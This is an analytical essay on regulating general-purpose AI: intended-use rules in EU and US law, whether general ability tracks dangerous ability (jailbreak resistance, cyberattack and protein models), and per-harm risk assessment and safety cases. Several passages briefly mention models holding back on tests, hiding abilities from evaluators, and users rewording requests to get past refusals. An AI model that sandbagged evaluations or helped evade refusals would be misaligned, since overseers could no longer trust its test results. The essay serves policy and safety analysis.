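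The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. A provider can choose to follow such a standard and be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Until December 2027, the company that sells its chatbot for "any task" has no high-risk duties under the Act for recruitment, whatever its terms say.

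### Medical claims in American law

In an older US system, a maker's description of its product can decide whether regulators review it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical use can therefore stay outside device review, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* observes that general-purpose language models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

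Congress has also excluded some medical software from the definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, one exclusion covers certain software that gives recommendations to health professionals and lets them review the basis for those recommendations themselves. This exclusion would not cover a chatbot that advises patients directly. But a chatbot with no medical purpose does not need an exclusion, because it does not meet the definition of a device.

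In January 2026, the FDA gave makers' claims more weight. It had previously treated products that estimate blood pressure as medical devices by nature, because blood pressure is so closely connected with hypertension. Under its new guidance on wellness products, no bodily measurement automatically disqualifies a product from the wellness category, and the decision depends on intended use, claims and risk (Covington, *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, 2026). Two wristbands could therefore take the same reading and have different legal status because one maker markets its band for fitness and the other for detecting disease. A wellness claim is still not enough by itself, since the product must also be low-risk (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*).

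The FDA will also ease enforcement for some programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to clinicians, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the same month. It lets users upload their health records and helps them understand test results, but OpenAI says it "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this statement should not settle whether the product is a medical device. The FDA may infer a maker's intent from any relevant source, including the product's design, how the maker distributes it and what the maker knows about its actual use. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health. Martin and Peile say that if it offers a health product without guardrails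 against diagnosis, the missing guardrails are part of the design and therefore evidence of intent.

Their argument is strongest for a product with "Health" in its name that reads medical records. It is weaker for a general chatbot, because a company can know about a use without wanting it, and can leave out a guardrail because it would also block harmless questions. Even so, American device law gives the FDA more room to look beyond a disclaimer than the current lack of chatbot review suggests.

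On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for views on assessing their risks before and after they reach the market. The paper rates a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Neither measure depends on what the maker claims, but both apply to medical devices, so a general chatbot might never be rated this way. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include model providers, wants the FDA to keep software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device out of the framework.

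European and American regulators could reach opposite conclusions when a company doesn't mention a use. If a company sells a general assistant without mentioning recruitment, paragraph 12 would probably count recruitment as an intended use. American device law usually won't cover a general assistant if the company never mentions medicine. Paragraph 12 also has less effect on medicine than on recruitment, because medical software generally becomes high-risk under the Act only through medical device law.

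### Telling the model to stay within its limits

A provider can put the limit into the product by instructing the model to respect it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested this with two popular language models, neither of which had FDA authorisation to support clinical decisions. They instructed the models to stay within the FDA's guidelines and gave them a range of clinical scenarios. Both models still readily gave the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a device.

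Weissman and colleagues suggest that it is hard to confine a language model's free text to what the FDA's rules allow. The maker of a conventional program can limit it to a fixed menu of outputs that leaves out diagnosis. A language model can express a diagnosis in many different ways, and whether the rules allow an output depends on details such as whether a clinician can review the reasoning behind it.

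The experiment is good evidence that an instruction alone can fail. It does not estimate how often chatbots break such an instruction in ordinary use, because Weissman and colleagues tested whether they could induce the models to break it. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The experiment did not test the strongest available controls, such as a separate filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. A provider that relies on an instruction should repeat the test on its own product and publish the failure rate.

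### From a declared limit to a real one

Terms of service have some effect. A large employer's lawyers may read them and forbid managers to use the chatbot for recruitment, especially if a breach could make the employer a provider under the Act. Smaller firms may never read them. The provider can find out how well its terms work by measuring how much forbidden use remains.

Suppose 10,000 employers want to rank job applicants with a chatbot, and each has 200 applicants a year, for a total of 2 million. If the provider's terms deter 30% of the employers, 1.4 million applicants remain exposed. If the chatbot also refuses 90% of the remaining requests, the number falls to 140,000. If reviews of suspicious accounts then stop half of those, it falls to 70,000. The number of exposed applicants varies by a factor of 20 across these three cases, even though the provider's declaration is the same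 in each.

These figures assume that an employer gives up after one refusal. If each employer tries three different wordings, and each has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

About 380,000 applicants, instead of 140,000, would then remain exposed before any account reviews. Testers therefore need to imitate a persistent manager as well as count refusals of a single obvious request.

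A chatbot with a declared limit needs some way to detect that a customer has started using it for recruitment and to stop helping, just as a self-driving car must detect that it is leaving its domain. The provider could look for accounts that upload many CVs, ask what the CVs are for, and close accounts that keep using the chatbot for recruitment. Random checks of conversations are less useful. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no applicant screening, the true share could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 a week for a chatbot with 100 million weekly conversations.

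Monitoring also tests whether the provider is serious about its exclusions. A provider that finds thousands of recruiters among its customers and keeps charging them has, in effect, accepted recruitment as one of its product's uses. A safety case that excludes recruitment should therefore state how many recruiters' accounts the provider found and what it did about them.

A provider can avoid much of this work by selling a narrower product. If a meeting assistant accepts only audio recordings and returns only minutes, a manager can't paste job applications into it. He could read them aloud, but few managers would. Even if the underlying model is as broad as any other, the limit holds for most customers because they can reach the model only through that product.

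A provider cannot use any of these controls once customers run a downloaded model on their own computers, where they can also train it further to remove its refusals. Honest customers can still learn from a declaration what the provider has not tested. To stop dishonest customers, the provider would have to release a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

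## Whether general ability brings dangerous ability with it

To release a model without dangerous abilities, a developer first has to check whether the model has any. Testing for every such ability is expensive, so regulators use breadth as a warning sign. This works only if models that get better at ordinary work also get better at dangerous work. In that case, regulators have reason to suspect a broad and capable model before anyone has tested it for a particular danger. Otherwise, they should measure the dangerous ability itself.

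### What an inability argument assumes

An inability argument holds that a model is too weak to cause a given harm, so it covers every use at once. Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might build one. Experts would agree on "red lines", which are abilities that would let a model cause a catastrophe. The developer would then test for each one, record its methods and results, and bring in outsiders to look for what its own staff missed.

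The sketch includes a safety margin because people keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and from software built around the model, and for some further training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

All of this assumes that a model lacks an ability if it fails a test for it. But testers may have used a poor prompt or withheld a tool that a criminal would have, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. They may also have made too few attempts. If a model fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be 3%, and at that rate someone who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

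A test can also become too easy to support an inability argument. Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on the model, it solved all 35 of the puzzles it attempted from Cybench, a public set of security puzzles. A perfect score does not show how much more the model could do. A developer needs harder puzzles to argue that a later model falls short of a higher red line.

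Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The company thinks the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. For that risk, it can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability, and has to rely on safeguards. It also thinks, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

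### Skills that combine

Breadth makes it harder to show that a model can't do a dangerous task, because such a task usually takes several skills and many tests measure one at a time. An X-ray model with one skill has no combinations to test. A model with 20 skills has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a model with 100 skills has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but testers have to work out which ones are not.

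A combined ability can also improve much faster than its parts. Suppose a cyberattack takes five steps, and a model has the same chance of success at each step, regardless of how the other steps go.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 3% |
| **80%** | 33% |
| **95%** | 77% |

Testers who measured a single step would see a moderate improvement in its success rate, from 50% to 80%, while the chance of a complete attack would rise about tenfold.

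Anthropic had a similar worry about Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could find complex security flaws. They were most concerned that it could turn those flaws into building blocks and combine the blocks into complete attacks.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has had to make its tests longer and harder since 2023. It began with questions in a chat, moved on to security puzzles, and now simulates attacks with many steps. Two years before it tested Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers gave it access and told it to attack. Those conditions suit a test of an inability argument, which has to hold even when someone is trying to cause harm,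 but the results are weaker evidence of how the model would do against a well-defended company.

A developer can avoid testing thousands of combinations if every dangerous one includes a step that the model cannot do. Anthropic's judgement about new weapons relies on this reasoning, because it treats rare expertise as the limiting factor. But a criminal may already have the missing expertise, or may get it from a second, specialised AI model, and testing the first model alone would not reveal this.

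### One factor behind many scores

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely general and dangerous abilities went together in the models of that time. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores and 78% among 27 base models, which have not had a chatbot's additional training. A model that did well on one test therefore usually did well on the others.

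Ren and colleagues turned the combination into a general score for each model. They compared it with the model's results on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Their measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For five models whose order differs only because two neighbours have swapped places, it is

1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9.

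Ren and colleagues found that general ability correlated with hazardous knowledge at about 0.88 in biology, 0.81 in chemistry and 0.86 in cybersecurity. They print these figures with a minus sign because they score hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety. Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about equally well, with correlations of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86.

These correlations for hazardous knowledge are about as high as those for ordinary tests. When one combination of scores accounts for 71% of the variation, a typical test in the set has a correlation with it of roughly √0.71, or 0.84.

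Ren and colleagues also tested three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The correlations between general ability and resistance ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, so the more capable models, which had more dangerous knowledge, were if anything slightly easier to jailbreak. Developers have since added separate filters, and Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. But these filters take extra work by the developer, and the 2024 results give no evidence that greater ability alone provides the same protection.

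Even with a correlation of 0.88, a regulator who uses general ability to identify hazardous models will make mistakes. Suppose that 100 models' scores follow a bell curve and that the regulator investigates the 50 with the highest general ability. About 42 of them will also be in the top half for hazardous knowledge. The other eight are false alarms, and the regulator will miss another eight models that are in the top half for hazardous knowledge but the bottom half for general ability.

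The correlation may also be lower among the models that regulators care about most. The chat models in the study ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024, and models that differ so much are easy to rank. Among ten leading models of similar ability, small differences in training could matter more. A high WMDP score also doesn't show that a model can guide somebody through a dangerous project, because the benchmark tests only knowledge.

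The study is also limited because all 26 models could attempt all 12 tests, so by that measure they were equally broad and differed in how well they did. It is therefore good evidence that a high level of general ability is a warning sign, but it provides little evidence about whether being able to do more kinds of task is one.

More recent results suggest that the common factor still exists. Burden and colleagues averaged four scores for each model, and the type of average they used made little difference to the results. This can only happen if each model's four scores are fairly close together. But Bengio and colleagues found that current models have "jagged" abilities, which is a reason not to rely on the common factor for any single task.

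### Where Claude Mythos's ability came from

A correlation does not explain why the abilities rise together, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* suggests a cause. It reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that the model's skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

General ability plausibly brings dangerous ability with it, because the ordinary and dangerous skills overlap so much. A programmer who repairs software has to find its flaws, and an attacker looks for the same flaws. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 reflect this overlap. The company lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, but its filters block riskier security work, and it accepts that they will also stop some harmless requests.

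Mythos is the clearest case so far of a developer producing a dangerous ability while aiming for useful ones. The model may still have learned a lot about security specifically, even without special training, because ordinary programming material includes reports of security flaws and the code that fixed them. That possibility hardly matters to a regulator, since a developer that trains a model to program well will probably include such material anyway.

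The lesson may not fully apply to other dangers. In computer security, a model that can write and run programs can do nearly all the work. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model does not automatically gain by getting better at programming.

Anthropic based its release decision on the ability it had measured. It gave companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's earlier models were also broad, but their breadth had not led it to restrict them in this way. General progress was a reason to expect dangerous ability, but the company needed security tests to find out how much the model had.

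### A protein model outside the EU rules

Specialised biological models might be dangerous despite being narrow. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works only with proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the tasks in living cells. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) trained the largest version of ESM3 on 2.78 billion natural proteins. They hid parts of the data and had the model fill in the gaps, much as a language model learns to predict words.

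ESM3 can complete a partial description of a protein. Hayes and colleagues used it to design a fluorescent protein, a common research tool, whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of the nearest known one. They estimate that natural fluorescent proteins this different are separated by more than 500 million years of evolution. ESM3 is therefore extremely capable in its own field, although it cannot do general language tasks such as writing an email.

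Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that a model like ESM3 should carry the EU's strictest duties but currently escapes them. They divide the path from a person's intention to a biological attack into seven steps, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They admit that these ratings are subjective and untested by experiment, and that the seven steps simplify the path by combining obstacles such as getting materials and avoiding detection into one step.

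ESM3 does not meet the language condition in the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which is the main legal obstacle to classifying it as one. It can accept and predict keywords about what a protein does, but it does not communicate with users in human language. The guidelines also cite models of physical systems as an example of narrow models.

Qureshi and colleagues find that the Act itself does not settle whether several tasks within one field make a "wide range". ESM3, for example, can complete a protein's sequence, predict its shape and describe its function, among other tasks. If these do not make a wide range, ESM3 cannot count as a systemic risk, however dangerous it is. The same uncertainty could apply to other well-known biological models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

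Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- **Designate ESM3 under the present Act.** The Commission would read "generality" broadly enough to include ESM3, then designate it as a systemic risk on its own initiative.
- **Revise the guidelines.** The Commission would drop the language requirement, add an exception to it, or count a model as general if it does many distinct tasks within one field.
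- **Amend the Act.** Lawmakers would let the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk whether or not it is general-purpose.
- **Use other EU laws.** The EU could add biological models to its export controls on products with both civilian and military uses, or cover them in new biosecurity or biotechnology legislation.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. But designation stretches the word "general" to cover a model that works only with proteins, and a provider could challenge that in court. Amending the Act would take longest, but it fits their argument best because they worry that ESM3 may be dangerous, not that it is general. Export controls would not stop somebody inside the EU from misusing a model.

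### Checking the compute figure

Qureshi and colleagues also say that the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is more than ten times the guidelines' threshold of 10²³ for a general-purpose model. This appears to be a mistake, because Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, and EvolutionaryScale also lists the largest version at 10²⁴.

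| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small, short training** | 1.4 billion | 80 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | About 150 times below |
| **Small, longer training** | 1.4 billion | 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 37 times below |
| **Medium** | 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10²² | 4 times below |
| **Large** | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11 times above |

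The usual estimate of training compute confirms this. For the small version with longer training,

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (3.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹.

A model of that size would need to train on about 127 trillion tokens to reach 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, but the entire ESM3 dataset has 771 billion unique tokens.

The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues focus on the small open version, which anyone can download for research. Even with the longer training EvolutionaryScale gave it, that version fails both parts of the guidelines' test, because it does not generate language and its compute is 37 times too low. The gap in the rules is wider than Qureshi and colleagues thought, and dropping the language requirement would help less than they expect. Without it, the large version would meet the test, but the Commission could bring the open one under the rules only by deciding, as an individual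 case, that its tasks were varied enough.

Lowering the compute threshold would not be a good solution. To include the open version, the EU would have to set it below 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would also cover a language model with one billion parameters trained on 450 billion tokens. Many such models are too weak to raise safety concerns.

The developers of ESM3 also filtered the training data of the open version to reduce the risk of misuse. The supplement to Hayes (2025) compares this version with one trained with the same compute but without the filter. With the filter, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell from 0.28 to 0.17, about the level of a simple method that uses no information about the protein family. For other proteins, it fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. The filter had less effect on accuracy in predicting the shapes of viral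 proteins, which fell from 0.60 to 0.56.

In this case, a developer removed much of one sensitive ability while barely affecting the rest of the model. Qureshi and colleagues do not consider the filter when they argue for regulating the open version, although the filter makes that version less worrying. The case is also a reason to measure sensitive abilities directly, since a regulator who looked only at size, compute or the number of tasks would see no difference between the filtered and unfiltered models.

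### Whether biological models are dangerous yet

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed research on language models and specialised biological tools and found that neither posed an immediate risk. They wanted researchers to study the whole path to an attack, including materials, laboratories and practical skill, and not only what a model knows.

Their case about language models rested partly on two experiments. In one, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned 45 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans of those with a language model did not score significantly higher. In the other, a study of 100 people, OpenAI found no significant benefit from GPT-4. An earlier study had been more alarming, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet.

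Peppin and colleagues thought biological tools were still unreliable even at their main tasks. They expected progress to be slow and uneven because training data is expensive and often private. Misusing a tool's output would also require expertise and equipment that few people have.

Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool can raise the risk by making several steps a little easier. They say Peppin and colleagues think a tool has to change the path on its own, but the review makes no claim that strong. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of seven steps, and a tool raises four of these chances to 60%. The overall chance roughly doubles, from 0.8% to 1.6%. If one of the other three steps instead has a chance of only one in 10,000, the tool still doubles the overall chance, but only from about 1.6 in a million to 3.2 in a million. Small improvements do multiply, as Qureshi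 and colleagues say, but the size of the danger depends on steps that the tool does not affect, as Peppin and colleagues say.

Part of the review is now out of date. It covers models from 2024 and earlier, and it found that language models add little to what people can already find on the internet. That finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's judgement in September 2026 that its model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon. Peppin and colleagues had expected such changes. They called biological harm from AI a future risk, said it would be irresponsible to dismiss it, and asked for continual reassessment.

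Both papers nevertheless give reasons not to use breadth as the test for biological risk. Peppin and colleagues recommend concentrating on models built or adapted for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models". They add that compute thresholds work poorly for biological tools because these need much less compute than the largest language models, and the figures for ESM3 support this. They also cite research in which general models struggled to outperform specialised models in the fields those models were built for.

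### False alarms and misses

Breadth by itself is a poor sign that a model is dangerous. It leads to many false alarms, because a small chatbot can attempt almost any task and still be too weak at all of them to help a criminal much. Narrow models that are strong in a dangerous field would also go undetected. The level of general ability is a much better sign for language models, as the correlations and the history of Mythos suggest, but it doesn't help identify a dangerous protein model.

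Suppose a regulator has 1,000 models. Of these, 200 are general-purpose, and 20 of those have a dangerous ability. The other 800 are narrow, and 10 of those have one. The regulator can't test every model thoroughly, so it has to choose which to test.

| Models the regulator tests | Number of tests | Dangerous models found, out of 30 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All general-purpose models** | 200 | 20 | 180 |
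| **All general-purpose models, and 40 narrow ones built for biology or computer security** | 240 | 29 | 211 |
| **The 60 most capable general-purpose models, and the same 40 narrow ones** | 100 | 28 | 72 |

The table is based on the assumptions that the tests are accurate, that the 60 most capable general-purpose models include 19 of the 20 dangerous general-purpose models, and that the 40 narrow models include nine of the ten dangerous narrow ones. Under these assumptions, the regulator that considers ability level and field runs half as many tests as the one that considers only breadth, and finds eight more dangerous models.

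However, a list of dangerous fields only covers dangers that somebody has thought of. A general-purpose model may acquire a harmful ability that is on nobody's list, and no specialised test will find it until someone writes one. A high level of general ability may be the only early warning regulators get of those dangers.

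## How to enter breadth in a risk assessment

Regulators can use general ability to choose which models to test, but someone must then judge the risk from the results. The simplest way is to report one failure rate for the whole model. For a general-purpose model, even an accurate overall rate can fail to show the most serious problem.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose that a chatbot answers a billion questions a week and that 1% of them are medical. It gives harmful answers to 5% of the medical questions and 0.1% of the rest. The weekly number of harmful answers is then

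(10 million × 0.05) + (990 million × 0.001) = 500,000 + 990,000 = 1.49 million,

or 0.149% of all answers. The company could truthfully advertise that more than 99.8% of its chatbot's answers are harmless.

Suppose a second company's chatbot answers only medical questions, receives the same 10 million a week and makes the same mistakes. Its average is 5%, almost 34 times the general chatbot's, although a patient is equally likely to get a harmful answer from either. The general chatbot looks safer only because its average includes 990 million questions about other things.

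The average rate of harmful answers can fall while the medical answers get worse. For example, an update to the general chatbot might halve the rate of harmful answers outside medicine, to 0.05%, but raise the medical rate to 8%.

| | Harmful medical answers a week | Other harmful answers a week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General chatbot** | 500,000 | 990,000 | 0.149% |
| **General chatbot after the update** | 800,000 | 495,000 | 0.130% |
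| **Medical chatbot** | 500,000 | 0 | 5% |

A provider that tracked only the average would record the update as an improvement, but if most of the other harmful answers were bad recipes, the update was probably a disaster.

The total number of harmful answers can mislead too. A small medical chatbot that answers a million questions a week, 10% of them harmfully, gives 100,000 harmful answers. A general-purpose model may give more in total, but if only 5% of its medical answers are harmful, a patient who uses it runs half the risk per question. A patient choosing a chatbot needs the rate for medical questions, while a health ministry also needs the total.

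The medical rate of 5% is itself an average. Suppose that 5% of the medical questions are about children's doses and that the chatbot answers 24% of these harmfully, compared with 4% of the others. The overall medical rate is still 5%, but the dose questions alone produce 120,000 harmful answers a week. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find groups with high failure rates in programs that sort cases into categories. Testers score how closely each case resembles the rest of the data, then look for features that the unusual cases share. They can stop dividing a category once the smaller groups have similar failure rates and consequences.

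### One harm at a time

The alternative to an average is a separate estimate for each harm. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, use the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. An assessor can break this down into five factors:

- ability, meaning how much the model can contribute to the harm or, for an accident, how often it gets the task wrong
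- access, meaning who can use that ability
- safeguards, meaning how often filters, human checks and other protections fail
- severity, meaning how much damage one failure does
- exposure, meaning how many people or cases a failure could affect

Take the harmful medical answers first. Anyone can use the chatbot, and it receives 10 million medical questions a week. Suppose that 90% of the people who get a harmful answer ignore it or check it with a doctor, and that 1% of those who follow it end up in hospital. The weekly number of hospital stays is

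10 million × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 500.

A deliberate attack needs a slightly different sum, because some attackers would succeed without the model. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get the chatbot's help with a known biological weapon, and that the safeguards fail to stop 5% of them. Its help raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The chatbot then adds

1,000 × 0.05 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.0045 attacks a year,

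or about one every 220 years. If each attack killed 10,000 people, that would be an average of 45 deaths a year.

Neither calculation includes the number of harmless questions, so adding a travel planner would not change either estimate. A specialised biology model with the same ability, users and safeguards would also add 0.0045 attacks a year. But if the provider offered the dangerous ability only to vetted laboratories, and 10 of the 1,000 would-be attackers still gained access, the estimate would fall by a factor of 100.

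The figures used to estimate the risk of an attack are uncertain. If the chance of success with the chatbot's help could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the estimate ranges from no extra attacks to about one every 20 years. An honest assessment would report that range and show that better evidence about the model's ability is more useful than another million tests of ordinary questions.

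### Where breadth changes the estimate

The first effect of breadth is to make the harms harder to list. Gipiškis and colleagues say the main difficulty at this stage is to avoid overlooking a source of risk. They recommend using experienced specialists and checklists, and offer their own catalogue as a checklist, but warn that it is incomplete.

If a team has a 95% chance of noticing each hazard, it will miss an average of 0.5 hazards for an X-ray model with 10 hazards and about 20 for a chatbot with 400. A second team with the same 95% chance, working independently, would reduce the chatbot's expected number of missed hazards to one. In practice, two teams with the same training and checklist will tend to miss the same hazards, so the second team should include people from the fields where customers use the model.

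Breadth can also change the five factors, sometimes for the better.

| Factor | Breadth can make it worse if | Breadth can make it better if |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | Skills from different fields combine into a dangerous one | Careful habits carry over from one task to another |
| **Access** | The provider opens the model to more kinds of customer | No clear way |
| **Safeguards** | Harmless requests look like dangerous ones, so filters let more through | The model understands enough context to recognise danger |
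| **Severity** | Many products fail together | One repair quickly fixes all of them |
| **Exposure** | More people come to depend on the model | No clear way |

Often none of these conditions holds, and breadth leaves the factor unchanged. For example, a chatbot's ability to write poetry does not change how much harm a wrong dose does.

The benefit of a shared repair can be large. Suppose 1,000 firms each have their own model with a similar fault, and each takes 60 days to find and fix it. If they all used one model and its provider fixed the fault in two days, customers would be exposed to it for a thirtieth of the time. The provider can claim this benefit only if the firms install the fix promptly and the fix does not introduce a new fault for all of them.

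Finally, the assessor has to consider the harms together. If a chatbot has 400 independent hazards, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident in a year is

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.039,

or about 4%. For a model with ten such hazards, it is 0.1%. A provider could therefore keep every single risk low and still have a product that is too dangerous overall. It also can't use 399 low risks to excuse one that is unacceptable by itself.

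### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also goes risk by risk, but its safety rules cover only systemic risks. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out what providers of the most advanced models agree to do if they sign. The chapter's chairs assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate what other countries will come to expect from AI developers.

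A provider begins by identifying risks. It must always assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. To help with this search, the chapter lists possible sources of risk, including the number of users, the use of a model for work that doesn't suit its abilities, and the ability to learn new tasks. The list does not include the number of tasks a model can already do.

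The provider then analyses each risk by writing scenarios, gathering outside information, testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity. The tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour, which may reveal hazards that nobody had listed. Testers must also match the skills of realistic attackers and test the model with the tools it will have in use. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a word such as "moderate".

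To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider normally sets measurable levels of ability in advance, including at least one that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each level would require. It must leave a safety margin because its tests may have missed something, the model may later improve, and people may get around the safeguards. The provider can proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall systemic risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding the model, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

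The chapter does not set a level of acceptable risk. Each provider writes and justifies its own criteria, so two companies could accept different chances of the same disaster. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that this decision involves moral as well as technical judgement, and that a company's safety engineers or managers should not make the moral judgement alone. They want it to reflect what society finds acceptable. The EU's AI Office receives each provider's reasoning and can question it, but this is a weaker check than a common limit.

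Providers also have to decide who is responsible for each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assigning these responsibilities matters more for a broad model because a company with 400 hazards to track can easily have some that no one is watching.

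The 500,000 harmful medical answers may not count as a systemic risk. They affect public health, and the chapter lists unreliable performance as a possible source of risk. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weaker chatbots give bad medical advice too. A provider might accept that newer models cause a distinct problem because people trust them more, but it could also reasonably argue that the law allows it to leave medical advice out of the assessment.

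### Separate arguments for models and products

The University of York's BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument covers ordinary harms as well as catastrophes. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues divide a safety case into linked arguments. The top one is an ethical argument about whether people share the benefits and risks fairly. Below it is an argument for each AI system in its setting, which depends on an argument about the model inside.

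This structure divides a broad model's risks between the argument about the model and the arguments about its uses. The argument about the model covers behaviours that are worrying in any product, such as hiding abilities during tests. A wrong dose in a discharge letter belongs in the hospital's argument, because the damage depends on who reads the letter. Habli and colleagues want high confidence that the model does not show the worrying behaviours, followed by an assessment of the risk once the setting is known. They would not call the model itself safe or unsafe.

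Their example of a satellite that detects wildfires shows why each hazard needs its own limit. A missed fire can grow, and crews sent to a false alarm may be away when a real fire starts. The satellite must therefore find 95% of the active fires in its images and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. A single accuracy figure would not be enough, because most images contain no fire and a program that never reported one could still be right nearly all the time.

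Developers can also use a named hazard to guide training. Habli and colleagues describe a program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that recommended a sudden large change in the dose of one drug in 35% of cases. Clinicians had made such changes in 3% of the same cases. After developers penalised these changes in training, the program's rate fell to 8%, which is still almost three times the clinicians' rate.

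The BIG argument works best when somebody knows the setting in which the model will be used. The provider of a public chatbot would need separate arguments for medical questions, legal questions and every other use, and the range of uses is open-ended. Habli and colleagues also ask for more case studies of real AI systems, and acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases improve safety.

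### Claims with conditions attached

Lee and colleagues offer a more detailed template for writing the individual arguments, based on a review of 112 studies. Each claim should state its context, the limits on what the system can do and what it assumes about the model's abilities. A hospital might claim that its letter-drafting tool is acceptably safe if it runs on a particular version of the model, has no access to the web and sends every letter to a doctor. The model's breadth doesn't weaken this claim as long as the conditions hold.

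The hospital can also use the conditions to decide when to check the claim again. Lee and colleagues note that a customer may be unable to stop a provider from replacing the model overnight. If that happens, the hospital can repeat only the tests that the change might affect.

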